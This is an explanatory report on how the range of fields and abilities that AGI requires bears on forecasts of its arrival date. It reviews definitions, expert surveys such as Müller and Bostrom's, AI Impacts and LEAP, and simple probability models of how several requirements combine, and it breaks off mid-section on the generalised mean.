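# How the breadth of knowledge required for artificial general intelligence affects forecasts of its arrival

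## What is being forecast, and what breadth of knowledge means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. No single academic field covers all of that work, or all the machinery that might do it. *AGI* (2023), a paper on the technology's uses in education, lists computer science, cognitive psychology, neurology and philosophy among the disciplines involved, and one could add mathematics and several branches of engineering. If AGI needs contributions from many fields, should people expect it sooner or later than they otherwise would?

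The breadth of knowledge required for AGI could make its forecast arrival later or earlier. Work that depends on many fields can stall in any of them, but work that can draw on many fields also has more places to find a solution. Which effect is larger, and whether either is large enough to matter, depends on how AGI is defined and what "breadth" refers to.

### AGI and high-level machine intelligence

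Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. He meant a machine that rivals the brain in complexity and speed and can stand in for human intelligence nearly anywhere. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.

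Later definitions have mostly dropped the part about the brain. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine definitions while drawing up a scale they call Levels of AGI, and recommended defining AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside. This choice bears directly on breadth because it makes whether anyone needs neuroscience to build AGI an open factual question. If AGI had to work like a brain, neuroscience would be required by definition.

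People still disagree about how much AGI has to do, and how well. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and tests ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, long-term memory and visual processing, but no motor skills. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. One of the sample definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) covers all human cognitive skills, at a level above the smartest humans. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among his proposed tests. That requires a robot body, so it adds a whole field, robotics, that a purely cognitive definition leaves out.

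It also matters whether a definition requires most abilities or all of them. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, a "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on *most* cognitive tasks, so it can have a few bad gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions built on human psychological tests require parity across the full profile of abilities, so a system with superb general knowledge and poor long-term memory fails. Builders could therefore meet a definition that requires "most" abilities before they achieve the hardest one, but not a definition that requires "all".

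By the loosest definitions, AGI may already have arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted. The journalist Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that some older definitions were met years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Forecasts are needed only for definitions that haven't been met, and for those the question of breadth remains open.

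Surveys of experts mostly avoid the term and ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define in different ways. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a new phrase free of old associations, and defined HLMI as a machine that performs at least as well as a typical person in most human professions. They later conceded that "most" was unclear, because it could mean most kinds of profession or the professions most people work in. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, set a much higher standard, which requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human matters in itself, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

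Those two definitions differ so much that a forecast date for HLMI means little without the definition used. A machine that could replace an average accountant, translator, lawyer and programmer, along with people in most other professions, yet could not rewire a house, might well meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but would not meet Grace and colleagues'. Small rewordings also cause problems. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that another team had altered the HLMI definition for its own survey, which makes much of that team's data hard to compare with the rest.

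### A timeline as a set of probabilities

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. People often state it as a single year, but properly it is a probability for each year. Here is an invented forecaster's timeline:

| By the end of | Probability that AGI exists |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 35% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% |

The remaining 25% covers every later date and the possibility that AGI never arrives. This forecaster's median is 2040, the year by which the probability of arrival reaches one half. The median is not a prediction that AGI will arrive in that year. The most probable five-year period is 2031 to 2035, well before the median.

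For a group of forecasters, "median" can instead mean the middle answer. Suppose three people put their 50% years at 2035, 2040 and 2090. The middle answer is 2040, while the ordinary average is 2055 because the one late answer raises it. AI Impacts instead fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves with equal weight, and reads off the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. If the three people give AGI a 60%, 50% and 10% chance of existing by 2040, the average for that year is 40%, so the pooled date falls after 2040 even though the middle answer is 2040. None of these summaries is wrong, but readers need to know which one a headline figure is.

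Stating the whole distribution also clarifies what "breadth delays AGI" means, because the same amount of doubt can move the median or leave it unchanged, depending on which years lose probability. Suppose the forecaster in the table comes to suspect that AGI depends on some slow-moving field, and shifts ten percentage points from the years 2041–2060 to the years after 2060. The chance of AGI by 2060 drops from 75% to 65%, but the median stays at 2040. If the ten points come from the years up to 2040 instead, the chance by 2040 falls to 40%, and the median moves eight years to 2048, assuming probability builds up evenly between 2040 and 2060.

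### Three things people call breadth

"AGI requires broad knowledge" can mean that its builders must draw on many fields, that the finished system must have many abilities, or that a person must know a great deal to judge when AGI will come. This report is mainly about how many fields the builders need. The three meanings are easy to confuse, but there are real cases in which one is true and another is not.

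AlphaFold was built using knowledge from several fields, but it does only one thing. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence, a problem that had been open for more than fifty years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how they built physical and biological knowledge into the design of a neural network. They drew on evolutionary biology by comparing related proteins, which gives clues about which parts of the chain sit close together. They also arranged some of the network's operations around triangles, because geometry requires the distances between any three points to be consistent with one another. Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold as superhuman and narrow.

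The main training task for a language model is very narrow, yet the resulting systems write programs, translate, and prove theorems. Language models are the best-known product of current methods, which train large neural networks with large amounts of data and computing power and include the refinements now in use. A neural network is a program with a huge number of adjustable values, and training adjusts these values to improve its outputs. For a language model, the main task is to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a text. Developers then refine the network with worked examples and with rewards for good answers, train it to reason in steps before it replies, and connect it to tools such as a web browser.

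Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks it is no accident that training on the narrow task of predicting text produced a wide range of abilities. Predicting text well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so in his view mastering language makes almost every other ability possible. People can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, holds that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet first. They disagree about whether the systems are general enough to count as AGI. It is much harder to deny that the narrow task produced the wide range of abilities, so it is unsafe to infer from the range of things AGI must do that its builders will need an equally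 wide range of sciences.

Forecasting AGI requires different knowledge from building it. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers know the technology and its recent history but are not experts in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that affect progress. They say a forecaster has to combine methods such as extending past trends, comparing AI with similar events in history, and applying economic models. An engineer might therefore know enough to help build AGI but still have a poor idea of when it will arrive, because that also depends on investment and the supply of chips. Someone who extends a trend line may need no neuroscience, even if the builders do.

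### What the fields could supply

Builders could use cognitive science to identify what an AI system lacks. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, drew on decades of research on human thinking to list ten faculties that a general system should have. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The researchers propose comparing AI systems on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. Their taxonomy is deliberately neutral about mechanisms, and it doesn't explain how to build the faculties. They also think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for machines.

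Neuroscience might supply mechanisms for AI, and it has some record of doing so if the study of animal behaviour counts. *Bridging Brains and Machines*, a 2025 review, traces reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to research on animal conditioning. It also traces attention, the central operation in today's language models, to work on human vision. So even the "narrow" recipe for language models includes some borrowed ideas. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, identifies three weaknesses of current AI: clumsy interaction with the physical world, brittle learning, and heavy use of energy and data. The brain offers possible models for remedying each, such as circuits that compute only when something changes. How much these weaknesses affect the arrival date depends partly on how AGI is defined, since physical clumsiness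 is no obstacle to a system that only has to think.

Building and running an artificial general intelligence takes engineering. Training a leading model can take tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and engineers have to design the chips, power them, and write software that keeps them all working on one network. Builders could use learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule drawn from examples will hold for new cases, to work out how much data a design needs, or whether any amount would be enough. That could spare them much trial and error, though trial and error can also succeed before anyone has the theory.

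### Four ways breadth could change the date

The most obvious effect of requiring broader knowledge is that there are more results to wait for. Suppose AGI needs both a better form of long-term memory, from neuroscience, and much cheaper chips. Then it cannot arrive before the later of the two, and adding another necessary result cannot make it arrive sooner. A requirement is called conjunctive when every one of several results is needed.

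Several fields can also mean more routes to success. Perhaps AGI could come from a memory system copied from the brain, from a purely mathematical design, or from a larger version of what developers already have. If these routes are disjunctive, meaning any one is enough, the fastest sets the date, and an extra route can make arrival earlier but not later. The statement "AGI will draw on neuroscience, cognitive science and engineering" doesn't specify whether AGI needs all of these fields or just one, and the two readings move the forecast in opposite directions.

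Combining knowledge from different fields also takes time. Two published results can go uncombined for years, because one person has to learn both fields or two specialists have to learn to understand each other. *NeuroAI and Beyond* argues that its programme needs a new generation of researchers trained in both neuroscience and engineering, and training them takes time. This delay pushes the date later, but by less if AI systems do some of the reading and translating between fields. If a forecaster's estimate for solving the memory problem already includes the time neuroscientists and engineers need to understand each other, adding a separate allowance for combining fields counts those years twice.

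Finally, specialists can misjudge how far away AGI is. Unlike the other effects, this changes the forecast but not when AGI arrives. A researcher who has spent ten years getting robots to grasp cups may conclude that AGI is remote, even though the definition in question does not require handling objects. Another, whose subfield has just had two years of rapid progress, may assume that other fields are about to advance as quickly. Because the errors can run in either direction, knowing that a forecaster is a specialist is not enough to tell whether the date should be earlier or later.

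## What expert surveys say about the fields needed and the date

Researchers have polled experts on the date of human-level AI since at least 1972, but only a few surveys also asked which fields would contribute. Those surveys offer the most direct test of whether experts expect human-level AI to arrive later if it requires a wider range of fields. If they do, those who expect slow or distant fields to contribute should give later dates.

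### Two early polls

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He asked how many years it would take for computers to have the intelligence of a human adult and what brain studies would contribute to machine intelligence, so his poll covered both the date and at least one outside field. Müller and Bostrom, who looked up earlier polls while preparing their own, don't give the answers about brain studies. For the date, they list 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These percentages add up to only 62, and would make more sense as numbers of people, with five of the 67 leaving the question blank. Either way, about seven in ten of the answers were fifty years or longer.

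The next poll to touch on both subjects took place in 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the field's founding meeting there. The participants included many prominent researchers, every surviving member of the 1956 meeting and a group of graduate students. One question was when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never".

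The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. Participants were much more hopeful about this than about machines simulating every aspect of intelligence, which only 19% expected within fifty years. Of the 89 who answered about the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", 49% expected sufficient understanding within fifty years (a few thought it already existed) and 21% said never. Of the 110 who answered a similar question about the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organised, 46% expected sufficient understanding within fifty years and 14% said never.

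Many participants seem to have expected something else to hold AI back even after neuroscientists understood the brain, since the dates given for understanding the brain and for building the machine were not close together. This is suggestive at best, because different numbers of people voted on each question, and simulating "every aspect" of intelligence is a stricter demand than simulating thought.

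### Both questions put to the same people

Müller and Bostrom carried out the most comprehensive survey of this kind in 2012 and 2013. They sent a short online questionnaire to four groups and received 170 replies from 549 invitations. The first group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and consisted mostly of theorists, who were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The second had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI in 2012, and most did technical work and thought the field should return to general intelligence as its goal. The other two groups were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups in both.

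The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that matches a typical person in most professions. It asked each person for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
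| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The often-quoted median of 2040 owes a lot to the AGI conferences, which supplied 42% of the replies. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. Theorists have a reputation for scepticism, so it is a little surprising that their median 50% date was only two years from that of the most-cited authors, who mostly did technical work.

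Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches "might contribute the most" to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and let them choose as many as they liked.

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
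| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Other methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Other methods that someone already knows | 23.7% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Complexity theory | 20.7% |
| No method at all | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

A cognitive architecture is a design for how the parts of a mind, such as memory, perception and planning, fit together in one system. Whole brain emulation would mean copying the structure of a particular brain into software. On the survey's list, 46% of the AGI conference-goers selected emulation and none of the most-cited authors did. This was the largest difference between the groups, and the only significant one Müller and Bostrom found.

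The shares add up to about 470%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five boxes. No approach was chosen by a majority. These experts clearly expected contributions from several directions, but that doesn't show they thought AGI *needs* several fields. Someone who ticked both neural networks and whole brain emulation might think that builders must have both, or that either could succeed without the other, and the survey response would be the same.

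The labels also overlap. More than a third of respondents ticked embodied systems, which learn by acting through a body, while hardly anyone ticked robotics, the field that builds bodies for machines. Müller and Bostrom call the list an eclectic mix and attach little importance to the particular options, so a gap of a few points between two approaches doesn't mean much.

### No link between the approach and the date

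Müller and Bostrom checked whether people who favoured particular approaches gave different dates. Their example was embodiment. People who think a machine needs a body might expect a longer wait, since bodies are slow and expensive to build and test. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation for embodied systems or any other approach on the list.

This is the only direct evidence from these surveys on whether experts' views about the fields needed affect their dates, and it counts somewhat against such an effect. With 170 replies, a very large effect would probably have been noticeable, such as those who ticked neuroscience typically putting HLMI a century later than everyone else.

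The survey could easily have missed a moderate effect, such as a ten-year delay, which would matter a great deal to anyone planning around AGI. The sample was small, with about 59 respondents who ticked embodied systems and about 110 who did not. Answers for the 50% date had a standard deviation of 153 years, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few people chose very distant ones. With that much variation, the average dates of the two groups would have to differ by nearly fifty years before chance became an unlikely explanation. A comparison based on the order of the answers would be less sensitive to a few extreme dates, but Müller and Bostrom report neither the test they used nor the size of the correlations.

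Opposite effects could also have cancelled out. Some people who ticked computational neuroscience may have seen it as one more thing to wait for and moved their dates later, while others may have seen it as one more way to succeed and moved theirs earlier. The average date would then barely change, even if they had all thought hard about breadth.

A better test of breadth would be whether people who ticked more boxes gave later dates. Müller and Bostrom don't report that comparison, but they put the anonymised answers online, so anyone could run it. The number of boxes would still be a rough measure, since some people tick freely and others tick only what they feel sure about.

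The order of the questions is another problem. Müller and Bostrom deliberately put the list of approaches first, so that respondents would think about what HLMI involves before they named a year. Every respondent therefore saw this reminder of how many fields might matter, which left no comparison group. An earlier survey that Sandberg and Bostrom ran in 2011 asked about dates first and had a median of 2050, ten years later than the larger survey's 2040. If a reminder of breadth made people more cautious, one would expect the larger survey to have the later median. But only 35 people answered in 2011, and they came from a different conference, so the comparison is weak evidence.

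### Who the experts were

Of the 170 respondents, 107 named computer science as their home discipline. Another 20 came from philosophy, 14 from psychology or cognitive science, 10 from mathematics or physics, 6 from other branches of engineering, and 3 from biology, physiology or neuroscience.

Most of the votes that put cognitive science top came from people outside the field. Around 80 people ticked it, and at most 14 of them came from psychology or cognitive science. About 70 people thought algorithms from computational neuroscience might contribute most, and at most three of them worked in biology or neuroscience. Computer scientists can say what they would like from brain research, but they are not especially well placed to say when neuroscientists will have it ready, and any forecast that relies on neuroscience depends on that timing. Respondents rated their own expertise on the survey's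 questions at 5.85 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9.

People who thought the subject misguided may also have stayed away. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, but got only three more answers, too few to show whether such absences had skewed the results. The respondent from the philosophy and theory conference put the 50% date 55 years later than that group's median, while the two from the group of most-cited authors expected HLMI earlier than was typical for their group.

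About 30 people (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", which implies that HLMI will never exist. Yet only seven people (4.1%) answered "never" when asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, and only two did so for the 10% chance. More than twenty people must have ticked the box without ruling out HLMI. Some may have misread it as "no *single* method will be enough", which is a claim about breadth and compatible with giving a date. Others may have been careless. Müller and Bostrom offer no explanation. At the 90% mark, 28 people answered "never", but the published totals don't show whether they were the same people who ticked the box.

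### The ranking and the systems of 2026

The strongest systems of 2026 combine neural networks, large datasets and fast hardware. In the 2013 survey, those three ranked fourth to sixth, each with between 35% and 40%, behind cognitive science, cognitive architectures and computational neuroscience.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers of recent progress. Pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of data, matches the three ingredients above quite closely. Reinforcement learning is harder to place because Müller and Bostrom did not offer it as an option, so anyone who had it in mind would have had to tick "other methods". Test-time compute, which means letting a model use more computation on a question before it answers, also depends on hardware. The last driver is agent scaffolding, the software around a model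 that lets it use tools and work through a long task. It loosely resembles a cognitive architecture, since it can supply memory and planning from outside the network.

The higher-ranked fields contributed some older ideas, such as those behind reinforcement learning and attention, but developers did not need to wait for a new account of human thinking. A forecaster in 2013 who assumed that progress required the top three approaches would have watched the wrong fields. They would have had a better chance of picking neural networks if they had treated all the popular approaches as possible routes and asked which was moving fastest.

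The experts' ranking may prove more accurate for abilities that current systems lack. If the missing part of AGI is something like human long-term memory, cognitive scientists or neuroscientists might supply it. But current systems gained their broad abilities with less help from those fields than the ranking would suggest, which is a reason to give less weight to any list of nominated fields that a forecast treats as requirements.

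### Every task and every occupation

The best-known surveys since then come from AI Impacts, a research group that polls researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Its surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts did not ask which fields AGI would need, but one of its results can be mistaken for a measurement of breadth.

Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which for AI Impacts means that machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Others gave dates for the "full automation of labor", which sets the same standard for every *occupation*. The pooled forecasts reached a 50% chance in these years:

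| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could already do every occupation. On a consistent view, then, the date for occupations can't be later than the date for tasks. If either demand is broader, it is the one about tasks, since people also do many things that belong to no occupation, yet that demand has the earlier date. The definitions therefore rule out reading the 69 years as the extra time machines need to master the wider range of knowledge that whole professions require.

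The gap is therefore an inconsistency, most likely caused by the framing of the questions, though no individual had to contradict themselves because different people answered the two versions. Grace and colleagues are more cautious, saying they don't know what accounts for the gap and calling it a framing effect insofar as both questions refer to the same event. They also point out other differences between the versions. Only the people asked about tasks were first told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured such a job may well give a later date for all jobs.

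Another change in wording also produced different dates. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and asked the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. In 2023 the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. An effect of breadth would have to be large to be noticeable alongside wording effects of this size.

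Measuring how the range of demands affects the date would require asking the same people, in the same wording, when machines will meet easier and harder demands. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel came close in 2009 with a survey of 21 people at an AGI conference, which Müller and Bostrom describe. The 50% dates were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing a Turing test (in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The harder tasks got later dates, as one would expect, with fifteen years between the school exam and Nobel-level research. But Nobel-level research is both harder and broader than a school exam, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

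Researchers brought their forecast forward from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023 because they had seen faster progress than they expected, in a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. The number of fields that AGI might draw on hardly changed in that time. Grace and colleagues also found that authors from four conferences and journals added in 2023 held similar opinions to authors from the original two, so a researcher's area of AI, at least when measured crudely by where they publish, made little difference.

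### Doubts about scaling current approaches

A more recent survey covered methods but not dates. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, included a poll with 475 participants in its report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

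Press coverage overstated the scope of this result. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presents it as a verdict on the direction of the whole field. But a respondent who thinks scaling alone will fall short can still expect AGI to consist mostly of what already exists, plus one or two new ideas. That respondent might expect those ideas in three years or in fifty, and the question doesn't distinguish between the two. The panel also prepared its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models trained to reason at length before answering were new, so it is unclear what counted as a "current approach". Some respondents may have considered these models the next idea, while others may have considered them more scaling.

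The 76% figure may not represent all 475 respondents either, because they could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76% is a share of only the people interested enough in AGI to answer them.

The answers on reasoning show more clearly what respondents thought was missing. AAAI asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to explicit statements, as in a logical proof, and was the dominant approach for much of the field's early history. Of those who answered, 61.8% put the minimum at half or more, and 24.8% put it at three quarters or more. These answers come closer than anything in Müller and Bostrom's survey to a claim that a particular approach is necessary.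 However, they concern only human-level reasoning and don't indicate how long the symbolic part would take. Much of that part already exists, since engineers have used symbolic reasoning programs for decades to check the designs of computer chips.

When asked whether research on embodied AI requires robotics or can rely on simulated worlds, 52% of respondents said robotics was useful and only 20% called it essential. Four in five also agreed that it helps to learn about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy. Both results come from the third of participants who chose this topic, yet even most of these enthusiasts did not call robotics essential. If experts usually mean "useful" when they name a field, their lists of fields give little reason to forecast a later date for AGI.

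The vast majority of AAAI's respondents gave AI as a primary field, but some also mentioned neuroscience, medicine, biology, sociology, philosophy, political science or economics, and 95% were interested in multidisciplinary research. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. That balance may matter for a question about scaling, because companies have most of the hardware needed to try it.

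### The current panel

The best source for current forecast dates is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Its experts include computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. The institute also polls members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, usually in geopolitics. A panel like this could in principle show whether people from different fields expect AGI at different times.

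The panel's latest published dates for AGI come from a survey in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

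The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that agreement doesn't come this century. With that included, the probability of agreement is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% around 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians that may come from different respondents.

Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional date of 2047. They know less about AI than the experts but have more practice at forecasting, and the two groups' dates were three years apart. The institute's summary gives no separate AGI dates for computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, so it doesn't show whether an expert's field affects the date they give. The panel also answered a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is close to asking about the fields needed, but the summary doesn't include those answers.

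LEAP's conditional date of 2050 is three years later than the 2047 that AI Impacts found in 2023, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet. AI Impacts asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, while LEAP's definition excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of tasks and accepts a higher cost. Different people answered the two surveys, and the need for the panel to agree may add some delay. Still, if the range of abilities in a definition strongly affected experts' dates, excluding all physical work should have produced an earlier one.

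The Forecasting Research Institute has had to correct how it presented one LEAP result. For a question about 2030, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. Its first major report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presented the answers as probabilities, so the average expert seemed to give rapid progress a 23% chance. But a forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, and who expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance. Readers objected, and the institute revised both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. In the revised report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question avoids this problem because panelists give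 the probability of a definite event, although that event is an agreement among panelists and could come some time after the system itself.

The panel's dates may be too late. Todd compared recent forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic. The panelists have begun to adjust. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technologies, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The underestimates over those 18 months suggest that experts have recently allowed too much time for obstacles, in whatever field, but they don't prove that a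 forecast for 2050 is wrong, particularly if the last few requirements are the hardest.

Later surveys have turned from dates to risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on the panel's next wave, covers catastrophes, cybercrime and restrictions on AI models. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. If governments or companies acted on that view, AGI could arrive later even if all the necessary knowledge existed. Müller and Bostrom, and later AI Impacts in its question about tasks, told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the dates respondents gave probably make little allowance for a deliberate slowdown.

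## How several requirements combine into one arrival date

AGI's arrival date depends heavily on how several requirements combine. Suppose researchers want one result from each of five fields, and each result takes 20 years on average from the day work on it starts.

If every result took exactly 20 years and five teams started today, all five results would arrive together, and the date of AGI would be the same whether it needed all of them or just one. But how long research takes is unpredictable. The simplest way to model this is to give each result an exponentially distributed waiting time, here averaging 20 years, which means the chance of success is the same every year (about 5%) however long the team has already worked. Some results then come quickly, while about one in twenty takes more than 60 years.

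### Five results and three different waits

Suppose first that each result builds on the one before, so nobody can start on the second until the first is finished. The waits add up, and the average total is 5 × 20 = 100 years.

Now suppose AGI needs all five results but the teams can work at the same time. Successes then come five times as fast as with one team, so the first arrives after 20/5 = 4 years on average. The other four teams still have a 5% chance each year, so the next success takes another 20/4 = 5 years. The third takes 6.7 more years, the fourth 10 and the last 20. The average total is 20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 46 years.

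Finally, suppose any one of the results would be enough. AGI then arrives with the first success, after 4 years.

The same list of fields therefore gives an average wait of 100 years if the work has to happen in sequence, 46 years if the teams can work in parallel, and 4 years if any one result is enough. The medians are about 93, 41 and 3 years. Adding a sixth field lengthens the average wait by 20 years in the first case and about 3 years in the second, and shortens it by about eight months in the third.

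The exponential assumption probably exaggerates the gap between 46 and 4, because teams usually make some progress before they succeed, so their finishing times vary less. Real fields also move at different speeds. Suppose one result takes 60 years on average and the other four take 5 years each. If AGI needs all five and the teams work in parallel, the average wait is about 61 years, so the four quick requirements add only about one year. In a case like this, a forecaster learns much more from studying the slowest field than from counting fields.

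### What shared causes do to the three answers

The example so far assumes that success in one field is independent of success in another. In practice, more funding or better computers can help many fields at once. If extra money doubled the speed of all five teams, the three waits would fall to 50, 23 and 2 years. The gap between the longest and shortest would shrink from 96 years to 48, but the longest would still be 25 times the shortest.

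A shared cause has a stronger effect if it can produce several results at once. Suppose half of each result's yearly chance of being achieved comes from work in its own field and half from a common breakthrough, such as a computer powerful enough to make all the remaining problems easy. Each result still takes 20 years on average. The table compares this case with the original one and with the extreme case in which only the common breakthrough matters.

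| How the results combine | Separate causes | Half shared | Entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI needs all five, in sequence | 100 years | 39 years | 20 years |
| AGI needs all five, in parallel | 46 years | 33 years | 20 years |
| AGI needs any one of the five | 4 years | 7 years | 20 years |

In the middle column, each field has a 2.5% yearly chance of its own, and the common breakthrough has another 2.5%. If any one result is enough, those six chances add up to 15% a year, so the average wait is 6.7 years.

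If the work has to happen in sequence, each stage lasts 20 years on average and has an even chance of ending with the common breakthrough, which also delivers everything else. The second stage is therefore necessary only half the time, the third a quarter of the time, and so on, so the expected total is 20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16), or about 39 years. If the teams work in parallel, the later stages last longer but are less likely to be necessary. These effects cancel exactly, so each of the five stages contributes an average of 6.7 years, for a total of about 33.

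When half the chance is shared, a sixth requirement adds about one year to the parallel case, rather than the three years it adds when the causes are separate. Language models are a partial example of a shared cause, since one family of training methods improved many abilities at once. The number of fields behind AGI should matter less to a forecaster who thinks they will mostly advance for the same reasons.

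### Weak links and the generalised mean

With waiting times, a result is either finished or missing, but a field can also be partly developed, and research can be fast in some respects and slow in others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, covers such cases by asking how much AI could speed up research if it were superb at some tasks and no help with the rest.

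Jones uses a formula called the generalised mean to combine performance on the separate tasks. The formula raises each task's performance score to a power θ (theta), averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/θ. The value of θ controls how far good performance on one task can make up for poor performance on another.

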